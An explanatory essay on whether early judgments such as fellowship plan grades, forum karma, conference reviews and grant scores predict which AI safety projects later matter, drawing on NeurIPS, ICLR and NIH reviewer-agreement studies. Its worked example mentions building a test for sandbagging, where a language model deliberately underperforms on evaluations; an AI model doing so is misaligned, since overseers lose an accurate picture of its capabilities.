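# Do early judgments of AI safety research predict which projects later matter?

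## Early judgments, later outcomes and the limits of a noisy score

AI safety researchers look for ways to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm. Some test what a model can do, some try to explain its inner workings, and some design rules for the companies that build models. The field has more proposals than money, mentors or conference places, so people must choose among projects long before anyone can see what will come of them. Fellowships grade research plans, funders score applications, conferences rate papers, and readers of online forums vote on posts. These are all early judgments, meaning scores, ranks, votes or awards that people give to a project or its proposer before anyone knows the project's results or influence.

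Early judgments of AI safety research can fail in different ways. The judges may disagree so much that a score is mostly luck. They may agree and still predict nothing. Or their scores may predict something easy to count, such as publication, that has little to do with making AI safer. Avoiding one of these failures is weak evidence of avoiding the others, since reviewers who agree closely can all be wrong.

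### One project, four judgments

In a hypothetical example, a researcher new to the field sets out in June 2026 to build a test for sandbagging, which is when a language model deliberately does worse on an evaluation than it could.

The researcher starts the work at MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security), a 12-week fellowship that pairs newcomers with experienced mentors, and writes a research plan there. In the winter of 2023–24, MATS paid former fellows to grade these plans out of 100, with 20 points for the account of what could go wrong with AI, 40 for the theory of change (how the work would help) and 40 for the planned activities and outputs. The median plan got 76. The review helps decide whether a fellow gets a funded extension of 6 to 12 months. According to MATS (2026), that decision depends on the mentor's endorsement and a double-blind review of the fellow's milestones,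 and about 75% of fellows continue. A plan's grade therefore matters most to fellows near the bottom of the cohort.

In August the researcher posts the first results on LessWrong, a forum where much AI safety discussion takes place. Readers vote the post up or down, and the weighted total of their votes, called karma, affects how long the post stays visible on the front page. At least a year later, members vote again in the forum's annual Review. *Are we full of bullshit?* explains that they nominate old posts, write short assessments of them and then vote on how important each one was. *Voting Results for the 2024 Review* reports that 363 people voted, and that the votes of those with more voting power on the site counted for more. Karma is therefore an early judgment of the post, and the Review vote comes late enough to serve as an outcome.

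In September a paper goes to ICLR 2027, the International Conference on Learning Representations. In *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To*, Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker (2026) counted 125,048 public reviews of 40,458 submissions by early November, or about three reviews a paper, on a scale with only four levels. ICLR accepted 32% of the papers it reviewed in 2024 and 2025. These reviewers know more than the plan's graders did because they have a finished paper, but they too must judge it before anyone else has tried the test. Their scores decide whether the conference accepts the paper, and Arbuzov and colleagues point out that hiring committees, funders and promotion panels then treat acceptance as evidence that the work is good.

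Finally, the researcher applies for funding to continue. *Our grantmaking process* describes how the AI Risk Mitigation (ARM) Fund handles applications, which is typical of small AI safety funders. One fund manager investigates the application, writes an assessment and scores the application from -5 to +5. Other managers may read both and add their own scores. The fund approves the grant if the average score passes a threshold somewhere between 2.5 and 3. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) used the same scale, and its threshold rose over the years from between 2.0 and 2.5 to 2.9. Its managers decided in 2026 to close it, and *Closing the LTFF* describes their plan to distribute up to three-quarters of the remaining money mainly through a new platform.

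That platform doesn't use a score. According to its announcement, *Lightcone Commons*, each evaluator puts projects in a funding order, in which one project gets money until the next dollar would do as much good at another, then both get money, and so on. Funders can rank projects in the same way, or they can rank the evaluators and let their money follow the evaluators' choices. The first round was to distribute $15 million to $25 million. Very few people's opinions can direct a lot of money. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, for example, had six recommenders for the $10 million to $20 million in the main track of its 2026 round.

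### Agreement, prediction and what to predict

Agreement is the extent to which independent judges give the same works the same scores or rank them in the same order. Predictive validity is how strongly an early judgment is associated with a later outcome. As *Inter-rater reliability and convergent validity of F1000Prime peer review* (2014) describes it, the evaluation must come before the work is published and can collect citations. If experts recommend a paper that is already published, and it also turns out to be well cited, the match shows that two measures converge, not that the experts predicted the citations.

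Researchers usually report either kind of association as a correlation, written r, a number from -1 to 1 that shows how closely two measures move together. At 0, neither measure helps predict the other. A variant, ρ, uses only the order of the cases and ignores the distances between them, which helps when scoring rules change. MATS's *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?*, an analysis of those research plans, uses ρ because each cohort's graders followed a different rubric, so an 80 in one year may not equal an 80 in the next.

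For yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether a fellow published, the usual measure is the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen success had a higher score than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. As a rough conversion, a correlation of 0.33 corresponds to an AUC of about 0.68 if scores and outcomes both follow bell curves and "success" means finishing in the top tenth.

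There is no good later outcome to check the judgment against. People would like to know whether the sandbagging test made a disaster less likely, but nobody can observe that, so they use substitutes.

Publication is the easiest outcome to count. MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* describes it as a narrow outcome that misses some kinds of impact and also depends on the mentor, the project and later opportunities. Citations record attention from other authors, whatever the reason. Adoption is a better measure of whether a project mattered, since a test that an AI company's evaluation team runs on every new model has clearly mattered to someone. But companies don't always publish which tests they run or where they got them, and a tool may spread because it is convenient.

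Mentors' ratings arrive sooner, and they come from people who watched the work. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* treats them as the right benchmark for selection. Mentors rate domain skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to the mission, but in practice the four are hard to tell apart. When MATS (2026) analysed the ratings across cohorts, a single factor of "overall quality" accounted for 60–70% of the variation. This looks like a halo effect, where a mentor's general impression influences every score. The ratings also cover only the period of the program.

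Later jobs are another possible measure of outcomes, but the people who report them are not a representative sample. MATS cautions that the 123 former fellows who chose to answer a 2025 survey lean heavily towards the engaged and successful.

That leaves retrospective ratings such as the LessWrong Review, which are the most direct measure of whether work later mattered. But many of the voters belong to the community that liked the post in the first place, so any blind spot in that community will affect both votes. One reader, in the discussion under *Are we full of bullshit?*, also objected that the Review looks for the best posts, and wanted a separate search for popular posts that later proved false.

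### How noise hides a real connection

If the graders of a research plan have some insight into which projects will work, how much of it would show up in the data? Unless a source is named, the numbers from here on are illustrations chosen to be realistic, not results from studies of safety projects.

Think of each judge's score as the sum of two parts. One part is the opinion that all competent judges of this project would share. The other is that judge's own error, from mood, haste, or a quirk of taste. If the scores of two judges correlate at r, then the shared part makes up a fraction r of the variation in a single score, and error makes up the other 1 - r. Now average the scores of k judges. The shared part stays as it was. The errors partly cancel, and their variation shrinks to (1 - r)/k. The shared part as a fraction of the whole is then

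reliability = kr / (1 + (k - 1)r)

If the correlation between two judges' scores is r = 0.2, the average score of three judges has a reliability of 0.6/1.4, or about 0.43. The average scores of two separate panels of three should also correlate at about 0.43. Arbuzov and colleagues estimate r at 0.19 for ICLR 2027, so 0.2 is not pessimistic.

The next step links reliability to prediction. Noise in either measure pulls a correlation towards zero, and by a known amount:

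observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the score × reliability of the outcome)

The "true" correlation here is the one we would see if both measures were free of random error, so that the score reflected only the judges' shared opinion. Suppose it is 0.5, which would be respectable foresight, and the outcome is measured without error. A score based on three reviews would then correlate with the outcome at about 0.33 (0.5 × √0.43). The table gives the same calculation for other numbers of reviews.

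| Reviews per project | Reliability of the average | Correlation one would observe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 0.56 | 0.37 |
| 10 | 0.71 | 0.42 |
| 20 | 0.83 | 0.46 |
| no limit | 1.00 | 0.50 |

*Illustrative figures: single reviews correlate 0.2, the true correlation is 0.5, and the outcome has no error.*

Most of the improvement comes from the first few reviews. Going from three reviews to twenty raises the correlation from 0.33 to 0.46, but at the three hours per review that Arbuzov and colleagues assume, it would take 51 more hours of expert time for every project. The outcome measure is noisy too, and if its reliability were only 0.5, the 0.33 would drop to 0.23. So a low correlation in a real data set can't show by itself that the judges lack insight. They may have a fair amount, but too few of them may have reviewed each project.

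The formula assumes that scorers' errors are independent, and on real panels they often aren't. At the ARM Fund, later scorers can read the lead manager's assessment before they score. If it sways them, their scores will agree more than their separate opinions would have, and the formula will overestimate their reliability.

The bottom row of the table shows another limit. The correlation never passes 0.5, however many judges one adds, because averaging removes only the errors on which judges differ. If every reviewer overrates work with impressive mathematics, averaging doesn't remove that error, and it even counts towards reliability. Arbuzov and colleagues acknowledge that "quality" in their model is whatever independent reviewers of a paper share, and that a shared judgment may be wrong.

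### Following only the winners

Most programs track only the people they accept. These people's early scores span a narrower range than the scores of all applicants, so the correlation between scores and later outcomes is weaker among them, even if the judges assess both groups equally well. Statisticians call this range restriction.

Return to the score that correlates 0.33 with the outcome across the whole pool, and suppose a program admits the top 30% by score and follows only them. Everyone in that group scored well, so their scores differ little. If scores follow a bell curve, the spread of scores in the top 30% (their standard deviation) is about 0.51 of the spread in the pool. Everything else that affects a project, from luck to the state of the researcher's health, varies as much as it ever did. Writing u for the ratio of the two spreads, the correlation among the admitted is

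ru / √(1 - r² + r²u²)

which for r = 0.33 and u = 0.51 comes to about 0.18. The program's own records would thus show little more than half of the connection that exists in the pool.

A correlation that small is also hard to detect. A researcher needs to follow about 70 projects to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.33 at the usual 5% significance level, and about 240 to detect one of 0.18. MATS places around 120 fellows in a cohort, and with 120 cases a real correlation of 0.18 would fail to reach significance about half the time. Many programs with useful scores should therefore expect to find no significant correlation when they check them.

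A similar pattern appears in the MATS admissions data. For the summer 2026 cohort, the program used language models to grade applicants against rubrics and combined the marks into a composite score. Mentors' research streams then ranked the finalists. MATS found that the composite's AUC for predicting which applicants a stream would rank was 0.82 in the whole pool of about 2,200, but only 0.68 among the finalists. Range restriction can explain much of the drop. The 0.82 is also somewhat inflated, because the composite helped choose the finalists and streams could rank only finalists. A mentor's ranking is also an early judgment, so these figures don't yet show which applicants did good research.

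Researchers who study university admissions often correct for range restriction by applying the formula in reverse. *Predictive validities* (2009) disputes this practice. It examines a report on the GRE, a test for applicants to graduate school, in which corrections raised one correlation from 0.24 to 0.38 and another from 0.25 to 0.50. It argues that a test that predicts poorly among the students in the study will probably predict poorly among real applicants too, and that the corrected figure makes the test look better than it is for actual admissions decisions.

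This objection has some merit. Applicants to a graduate school or safety fellowship have already selected themselves, so an admissions office doesn't need a correlation corrected to represent some wider population. The correction also assumes that the pattern among admitted applicants continues below the cutoff, where nobody has looked. But the uncorrected figure can mislead just as badly. A program that wants to know whether its scores help it choose among all its applicants needs the correlation among all of them. The figure for admitted fellows suits a narrower decision, such as which fellows to extend. The surest remedy is to find out what happened to the rejected people and papers. *Inter-rater reliability and convergent validity of F1000Prime peer review* endorses this for journals, where the most important step is to compare the impact of accepted papers with that of rejected papers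 published elsewhere.

### What a weak score is worth

A panel whose scores have a correlation of 0.33 with later outcomes will choose better on average than it would by drawing lots, even though differences in score account for only about a ninth of the variation in outcomes (0.33 squared is 0.11).

The expected gain in average outcome from selecting projects by score, in standard deviations, is the correlation between score and outcome multiplied by the number of standard deviations by which the selected group's average score exceeds the pool's. In a bell curve, the top 10% average 1.75 standard deviations above the mean. Choosing them by a score that correlates 0.33 with the outcome puts their average outcome about 0.57 standard deviations above the pool's, at roughly the 72nd percentile. With twenty reviews per project instead of three, the gain would be 0.80 standard deviations, and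 with a score that predicted outcomes perfectly, it would be 1.75.

On these figures, about 23 of every 100 projects the panel picks would turn out to be in the best tenth, compared with 10 if it picked at random. Because the panel picks as many projects as there are in the best tenth, it would also reject about 77 of every 100 projects in that tenth. A funder making many grants can therefore do much better than chance by using the score, but a rejection gives any one researcher little reason to give up.

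### When a few projects hold most of the value

The analysis so far places outcomes on a bell curve, with the best project only a few standard deviations above the ordinary one. Most people who fund safety research don't think value is distributed that way. EA Funds, which launched its Transformative AI Fund in 2026, warns donors that "most grants will return little or nothing" and that an occasional large success has to make up for the rest. The ARM Fund calls its approach hits-based giving. MATS similarly defended its demanding admissions tests by saying that most of the program's expected impact comes from the most promising applicants. These are working beliefs rather than measurements, but the history of other kinds of research makes them plausible, and if they are right, the arithmetic changes.

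If the score and the bell curve of project quality stay the same, but each standard deviation of quality makes a project about seven times as valuable, the best 1% of projects hold about 37% of all the value, and the best tenth about 76%. The correlation between score and value falls to roughly 0.09, even though the judging hasn't changed, because a few enormous values dominate the calculation and the scores don't vary widely enough to match them. The rank correlation ρ, which depends only on the order of the projects, stays at about 0.31.

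A panel that picked the top tenth of projects by this score would get about 2.6 times the average value per project, even though the ordinary correlation between score and value is only 0.09. Value is so concentrated in a few projects that even a slightly better chance of including one of them greatly raises the expected value of the panel's picks. The ordinary correlation is therefore a bad guide to how useful the score is.

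It also takes many rounds of funding to find out whether a panel can pick good projects. In this example, a panel that funds ten projects out of a hundred has about a one in three chance of including the best one, compared with one in ten for a panel with no insight. Even the better panel will miss the best project in most rounds, and its grants will look mediocre. Few safety funders have run enough rounds with the same people and the same rules to tell the two panels apart.

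Heavy tails also raise a doubt about averaging scores. A project that three fund managers score at +5, +5 and -2 averages 2.7, below one that all three score at +3. If the most successful projects tend to divide the judges, which is an empirical question, a panel that goes by the average will consistently be too cautious.

### Scores that help to cause success

The last difficulty is that people act on the scores. A fellow with a good plan gets six more months of salary and mentoring. A post with high karma stays where people will see it. Even the late vote draws attention to posts, since a commenter on *Are we full of bullshit?* notes that much of the impact of writing a review comes from bringing the old post back to the front page. An accepted paper looks better to hiring committees. If these projects then do well, the judges may have foreseen the success or helped cause it.

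Giving more support to projects that score well can make uninformative scores look predictive. Suppose a fellowship's plan scores contain no information, but the program extends the top 30% of fellows by score, and the extra months improve their outcomes by one standard deviation. Across the whole cohort, the correlation between plan scores and later outcomes would be about 0.32, practically the same as the 0.33 from the panel with real insight.

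Following all the fellows mixes foresight with the effect of the award. Among the extended fellows alone, the false correlation falls to zero, as it should, because they all had the same help. But restricting the group this way also hides most of any foresight, shrinking a real correlation of 0.33 to 0.18.

The judgments also influence one another. For the extension that began in spring 2024, MATS chose fellows by their mentors' endorsements, the quality of their research plans, and whether they had won independent funding, usually from the Long-Term Future Fund or the foundation Open Philanthropy. It accepted 72% of the 50 applicants. MATS had designed the research plan around the Long-Term Future Fund's application form, so anyone who later used that fund's grants to test the plan scores would largely be comparing two assessments of the same document. Shared platforms could make judgments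 even less independent. Lightcone Commons imports applications from other funders and lets evaluators read one another's assessments, which probably improves grants but reduces the number of independent opinions.

Some designs can separate the two effects. Comparing projects just above a funding threshold with projects just below it shows roughly what the money adds, because the judges thought the two groups were about equally good. A program can also record a score and keep it from everyone who makes decisions until the outcomes are known. Or it can assign some places by lottery to applicants across the whole range of scores and check whether the high scorers among them do better with the same support. That would be the cleanest test, but the program would have to give scarce places to people its own judges rated low.

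## Repeated reviews of the same papers and grant applications

The simplest way to find out how much of a score is luck is to have a second group of judges score the same work without seeing the first group's scores. The organisers of NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, have done this twice. Other researchers have done it on a smaller scale with grant applications to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). At most a small part of the work reviewed was about AI safety, but safety researchers send papers to the same conferences, and safety funders rely on panels that are just as small.

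### Two committees, one conference

NeurIPS received 1,678 papers in 2014. Its program chairs, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, randomly chose about a tenth of them and randomly split the reviewers into two committees. Each committee reviewed the chosen papers in the usual way, with at least three reviewers per paper, a written reply from the authors, and a final decision by the program chairs and senior researchers called area chairs. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) reports that 166 papers completed the process. Both committees accepted 22 of them, both rejected 101, and the committees disagreed on the other 43.

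The committees therefore gave the same verdict on about three-quarters of the papers. But most of these agreements were rejections, and two committees that each reject three papers in four will often reject the same ones by chance. Of the papers that one committee accepted, the other accepted only about half, compared with about a quarter if both had picked at random. The figure of one half is a rough estimate, because each committee accepted only 40-odd of the test papers. Cortes and Lawrence give a plausible range of 38% to 64%.

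By 2021 NeurIPS was getting more than five times as many papers as in 2014, and researchers often complained that reviewing had become noisier. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, repeated the experiment with 882 papers. The reviewers didn't know about it, and the submitting authors learned of it just before they received two sets of reviews. The committees disagreed on 203 papers, or 23.0%. On average, each committee rejected 50.6% of the papers that the other accepted, compared with about 77% if they had picked at random. This is almost the same result as in 2014. The 23.0% slightly understates the disagreement because it counts 118 papers that authors withdrew after seeing their reviews as agreements. Without those papers, the committees disagreed on 27%.

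The two committees' average scores correlated at 0.575 before any discussion. The reliability formula given earlier implies that two single reviews of the same paper would correlate at about 0.31 if each committee had three reviewers per paper, or about 0.25 if it had four.

Many of the split decisions were close calls. Area chairs had marked whether a paper could move up or down a category, and if those near misses count as agreement, the committees disagreed on only 16.0% of papers. Beygelzimer and colleagues also showed chairs the other committee's reviews and asked what they now thought. The chairs called the paper borderline in 48% of answers, stood by their own decision in 45%, and said the other committee was right in 7%. Sometimes one committee had found a faulty proof or closely related earlier work that the other had missed. On 24 papers, the two committees reached opposite decisions,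 each unanimously.

The committees agreed least about which papers were the best. They picked 29 and 25 papers for talks and "spotlights", and only three papers were on both lists. About 89% of each committee's choices were missing from the other's list, compared with 97% for random picks. The chairs chose these papers partly for their broad appeal, so the comparison doesn't test scoring alone. The result is still discouraging for a funder who believes that a handful of projects hold most of the value, because the committees did little better than chance at agreeing on the top papers.

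### What became of the 2014 papers

Seven years after the 2014 conference, Cortes and Lawrence looked up how often other authors had cited the papers. They took the logarithm of each citation count so that a few famous papers wouldn't dominate. Among the 414 accepted papers, the correlation between reviewers' average scores and citations was 0.05 (standard error 0.05), too small to detect a connection. They also traced 680 of the 1,264 rejected papers, 427 of which had come out at other venues. Among the rejected papers, the correlation was 0.22. They conclude that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but bad at picking out the best ones.

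Range restriction could produce part of this pattern. The accepted papers were roughly the top quarter by score, so their scores varied less than those of the rejected papers. If scores follow a bell curve and are equally strongly related to citations throughout, a correlation of 0.22 among rejected papers implies about 0.30 in the whole pool and about 0.15 among accepted papers. The observed correlation among accepted papers was 0.05, about two standard errors below the implied 0.15. Reviewers' scores do seem to have predicted citations less well among the higher-scoring papers, but the evidence is thin.

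The figure for rejected papers also has problems, because nearly half of them are missing, and many of those probably never appeared anywhere. A rejected paper with good scores may also have found a better-known venue, which would have brought it more readers. Still, a low score did not always mean few citations, since the most cited of the rejected papers has more citations than all but two of the accepted ones.

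### Estimating noise without a second committee

ICLR has never run a two-committee experiment, but it publishes its reviewers' ratings. Arbuzov and colleagues used the ratings from 2023 to 2027 to estimate what such an experiment would show. In their model, each paper has a quality, and each reviewer sees that quality plus some error, then picks the nearest level on the rating form. The main unknown is the size of these errors relative to the differences in quality between papers. Arbuzov and colleagues chose the value that best reproduced how often each combination of ratings occurred, such as two 2s and a 3.

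This ratio, which they call the noise, rose from 2.73 in 2023 to 4.21 in 2027. The correlation between two readings of the same paper is 1/(1 + noise), so it fell from 0.27 to 0.19. These estimates come from real ratings but depend on the model. The 2023 value is close to what the NeurIPS experiment implies for single reviews, which gives some reason to trust the method.

Careless reviewing doesn't seem to be the cause. Between 2023 and 2025, when the rating scale stayed the same, the variance among reviews of the same paper fell by about a tenth, from 2.27 to 2.05, while the variance between papers fell by about a third, from 0.73 to 0.49. Reviewers gave fewer clear accepts, and more papers ended up near the cutoff, where an ordinary difference of opinion decides the result. The new submissions may have been mostly middling, or reviewers may have grown reluctant to give high ratings, but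 we can't tell which from the ratings.

The best-known numbers from this work are simulated, not observed at ICLR. Arbuzov and colleagues simulated a conference with each year's noise, rating scale and number of reviews, accepted the top 32% of papers by average rating, and then reran it with fresh reviewers. The second run accepted 56% of the papers accepted in the first at the 2023 settings and 47% at the 2027 settings, compared with 32% under random selection. The 47% figure isn't directly comparable with the half of accepted papers that NeurIPS committees had in common, because NeurIPS accepted a smaller share of its papers and a shorter list is harder to reproduce.

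Most of the drop in the last year came from changes to the review form and the number of reviews. When Arbuzov and colleagues raised only the noise in their simulated 2026 conference, the share of selected papers that a rerun selected again fell from 52.4% to 51.6%. It fell to 46.9% when they also switched to 2027's four-level rating scale and reduced the reviews per paper from nearly four to three. With so few levels, 21% of the simulated papers had an average rating exactly at the cutoff, and the simulation chose among them at random. A real area chair would read the reviews of tied papers before choosing, so the actual loss may be smaller.

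The simulated 2027 conference rejected a quarter of the papers in the top tenth by quality. Quality here means only the reviewers' shared opinion, so some of those papers could still turn out to be wrong or useless.

### When discussion produces agreement

At most conferences, some reviewers change their ratings after reading authors' replies and one another's comments. *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process* (Kargaran, Nikeghbal and colleagues, 2025) compares ICLR's ratings before and after this stage. Reviewers left 81% of ratings unchanged in 2024 and 75% in 2025, and nearly all the changes were increases. On average, ratings of the same paper ended up 9–10% closer together. The changes pushed nearly a fifth of the papers out of the top 30%.

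Arbuzov and colleagues reanalysed the same records, leaving out withdrawn papers. In 2025 the correlation between two reviews of the same paper rose from 0.15 to 0.33. A conference organiser could easily take this increase as a sign that discussion works.

Greater agreement among reviewers might not make their ratings more accurate. Suppose paper A has ratings of 6, 6 and 3, while paper B has 6, 5 and 5. B is ahead, with an average of 5.3 against 5. Then A's critical reviewer gives in and raises the 3 to a 6. A's reviewers now agree perfectly and A overtakes B, but nobody has learned anything about either paper. If the 3 reflected a real weakness, the ranking no longer takes it into account. A may also be accepted instead of B, because the conference has a limited number of places.

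In 2025, real reviewers raised 51% of the ratings that were more than 2.5 points below the paper's other reviews, but lowered only 5% of those at least 2.5 points above them. Arbuzov and colleagues simulated this behaviour by giving artificial papers first-round ratings, then changing each rating the way real reviewers in a similar position had changed theirs. The changes depended only on the ratings, so they added no new information about the papers. At the 2025 settings, the changes raised the correlation between reviews from 0.15 to 0.26, but reduced the share of selected papers that were among the best 32% by quality from 61.3% to 57.7%. About a third of the papers selected only after the changes were among the best 32%, compared with half of the papers they displaced.

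The simulation shows that agreement can rise while selection gets worse. This may not happen at ICLR, because a real author reply may clear up a misunderstanding or supply a missing experiment. Kargaran and colleagues found that score increases were more likely after replies that clarified points with evidence. They had no control group of reviewers who never saw the other reviews, so they couldn't tell whether reviewers were persuaded by the evidence or felt pressure to conform.

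Comparing two committees that review the same papers is a better test of whether discussion helps. If discussion brings each committee closer to the truth about a paper, it should also bring their scores closer together. At NeurIPS in 2021, the correlation between the two committees' average scores barely rose, from 0.575 before discussion to 0.586 after. However, some authors put more effort into answering the committee that seemed more likely to accept their paper. For 50 papers, they replied only to the committee with the higher average score. This may have driven the committees' scores apart and hidden some benefit from discussion.

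### The same grant applications, scored again

A study of NIH grant review found a sharper contrast between agreement within panels and agreement between them. Pier's team recreated the agency's review process with four panels that scored the same pool of applications. The NIH spent more than 80% of its $30.3 billion budget on peer-reviewed grants in 2016 (Pier 2017). Carnes and Pier (2017) measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Alpha was 0.08 among individual reviewers before discussion. After discussion, it was 0.67 within panels and -0.05 between them. Each panel had reached a consensus that the other panels didn't share, so someone who observed only one panel would have thought the scores fairly reliable.

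Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018), in *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, analyzed 83 ratings that individual reviewers gave to 25 applications before discussion. They estimated the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between applications, at zero (95% confidence interval 0 to 0.14). They concluded that the outcome seemed to depend more on the reviewer than on the proposed research. In a university account of the work, *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great*, Hamilton (2018) quotes the team's surprise that each reviewer was consistent in turning weaknesses into a score, even though reviewers differed from one another in how they did this.

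But the NIH had funded all 25 applications, some of them after a revision. Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021), in *When zero may not be zero*, object that reviewers can show little agreement when the applications barely differ in quality. They analysed 2,076 NIH applications of every quality and found an intraclass correlation of 0.34 for one reviewer and 0.61 for the average of three. The estimate fell to zero when they kept only the best-scoring applications, if these were fewer than about 70% of the total.

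The objection is sound, but that demonstration exaggerates the effect. Erosheva and colleagues ranked the applications by the same scores whose agreement they then measured. Cutting the list that way removes differences between average scores but leaves the spread of scores within each application, so the estimate soon falls to zero. Pier's applications had passed an earlier, separate review. Assuming a bell curve, a correlation of 0.34 would drop to about 0.21 if that review had picked the top 18% by the average of three scores, and to about 0.10 if it had picked the true top 18%. The upper end of Pier's confidence interval lies between these values. So the strength of the applications explains much of the low agreement, and perhaps all of it.

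Forscher, Cox and colleagues (2019) studied a wider range of applications in *How many reviewers are required to obtain reliable evaluations*. They had 412 scientists review 48 NIH proposals, half of which the agency had turned down in the form the reviewers saw. Each proposal got about 26 reviews. The average of three reviews had a reliability of only 0.2, and reaching 0.5 would take 12. The study doesn't settle how bad the problem is, because the reviewers held no panel discussion and the sample still lacked very weak proposals. All 48 eventually won funding, after any revisions.

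The largest data set shows more agreement. Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree*, studied 134,991 reviews at four Norwegian funders and found average intraclass correlations between 0.50 and 0.65. Some reviewers' consistent tendency to disagree with colleagues accounted for only 3.1% of the variation in disagreement, so correcting for it wouldn't help much. Reviewers whom funders had picked for their knowledge of the subject disagreed slightly more than general panel members.

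Grant reviewers, like conference committees, agree more often on what to reject. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding*, pairs of reviewers agreed on whether an application deserved funding for 81–82% of the poorer applications but only 33–35% of the best. Part of that gap is arithmetic, as with the shared rejections at NeurIPS. The gap is also consistent with the stronger link with citations among rejected papers, and suggests that a small panel is better at screening out weak proposals than at ranking the rest.

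### How agreement limits prediction

Panels that all predicted the same outcome well would have to agree with one another. If every panel from a large pool of similar reviewers had scores that correlated 0.8 with the outcome, any two panels' scores would correlate at least 0.64 (0.8 squared) on average. The square root of the correlation between panels is therefore the highest correlation with any outcome that a typical panel can reach.

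| Score | Agreement | Highest possible correlation with an outcome |
|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2014, committee average | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| NeurIPS 2021, committee average before discussion | 0.58 | 0.76 |
| ICLR 2027, average of three reviews (model estimate) | 0.42 | 0.65 |
| NIH, all applications, average of three reviews | 0.61 | 0.78 |
| NIH, 48 fairly strong proposals, average of three reviews | 0.20 | 0.45 |

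*The last column is the square root of the agreement. It applies to typical panels, and an unusually perceptive judge could do better.*

These limits are fairly loose, and a panel that reached even the lowest of them would be very useful to a funder. For the 2014 NeurIPS papers, the limit was 0.74, but the actual correlation with citations across the whole pool was roughly estimated at 0.30. On these numbers, adding enough reviewers to average away all their individual errors would have raised the correlation to only about 0.4.

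High agreement between reviewers doesn't show that they can predict which work will matter. Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees that accepted papers for having long reference lists would agree almost perfectly, and both would be wrong. In a more realistic example from the NIH data, Forscher and colleagues found that reviewers agreed most about the quality of the investigator, possibly because they can count past grants and publications. Reviewers agreed much less about a proposal's significance, where it would take 17 or more of them to reach a reliability of 0.5.

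The scores reviewers agree on most can even be the least predictive. In 2014 NeurIPS reviewers also marked whether each paper could have a major impact. The two committees' average impact marks correlated at only 0.27, half the figure for the main quality score. But among accepted papers, the impact mark correlated with citations at 0.16, compared with 0.05 for the quality score. Reviewers' stated confidence in their own reviews had a higher correlation with citations, 0.25, perhaps because clear papers are easier both to judge and to cite. The comparison somewhat understates how well the quality score predicts citations, because the conference had selected papers on that score and so narrowed its range.

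Cortes and Lawrence also see some merit in inconsistency. If judges make mistakes, it may be better that they make different ones, because a kind of work that one committee undervalues may still be accepted by another. Applying to several funders helps a safety researcher with an unusual project only if the funders' judgments differ.

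## Experiments in which researchers judge research ideas

In an experiment, researchers can judge an anonymous idea alone, whereas conference reviewers see a finished paper and grant panels usually see the applicant's record along with the plan. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, collected such judgments of AI safety proposals and checked how often researchers preferred the same ones. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, had researchers carry out ideas about language models to see how well the ideas' initial scores held up.

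### Ten safety researchers, 135 proposals

Baig and colleagues wanted to know whether AI models can judge safety research, and needed human judgments for comparison. They began with 93 proposals that staff at Anthropic, Redwood Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had pitched to the Anthropic Fellows Program, a four-month research fellowship. Claude Opus 4.6, a language model, inferred questions that might have prompted these proposals, then wrote 80 short proposals for each question. After several rounds of filtering, mostly by models, three proposals remained for each of 45 questions.

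The judges were ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety. Each proposal got scores from four of them, on a scale from 1 (typical language-model output) to 5 (the work of an experienced full-time researcher). The judges also marked their confidence on each question as weak, medium or strong. They had 90 minutes to score 15 proposals alone, then an hour in pairs to discuss their disagreements before each revised their own scores.

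To measure agreement, Baig and colleagues took two proposals that one researcher had scored differently and checked whether the researchers in the other pair preferred the same one. Agreement by chance would be 50%. Before discussion, the researchers agreed 53% of the time. After discussion, they agreed 68% of the time on judgments that a researcher had made with strong confidence. The other pair had taken no part in the conversation, so the increase can't come simply from partners persuading each other.

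Discussion doesn't account for all 15 points, though. Strong-confidence judgments already had 59% agreement before anyone talked, and across all levels of confidence, agreement after discussion was 49%, slightly lower than before. The 68% also comes from only about 60 comparisons, so the rise from 59% could be chance. Still, talking may have added something that pooling opinions didn't, since agreement was only 57% when Baig and colleagues averaged two partners' scores from before the conversation.

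If scores follow a bell curve, 53% agreement corresponds to a correlation of about 0.09 between two researchers' scores. With 370 comparisons, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about zero to 0.25, a range that includes the estimate of 0.19 for reviewers at ICLR 2027. The proposals were also unusually alike. One model had written them all to the same template, the filters had removed many weak ones, and 72% of the researchers' scores were 2s or 3s. This similarity may have lowered agreement, as it probably did for the NIH applications that had all won funding. Applications to a real safety fund probably vary more, so its judges may agree more often.

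### Choosing the clear cases

A test for AI models needs fairly definite answers, so Baig and colleagues kept only pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored at least two points apart, after discussion and with strong confidence. Among proposals for the same question, this raised agreement from 68% to 83% but left only 18 comparisons. To get more, they also paired proposals for different questions if the same researcher had scored both. That produced 166 pairs, but one proposal was in 40 of them, so they limited each proposal to ten pairs. This left 92 pairs drawn from 50 proposals.

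For many of these pairs, no researcher outside the original discussion had scored both proposals. Baig and colleagues therefore drew a score for each proposal from someone in the opposing pair and compared the two scores. The comparison matched the original preference 77% of the time. Their summary of the work also gives a more conventional figure of 83%, which covers only the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals.

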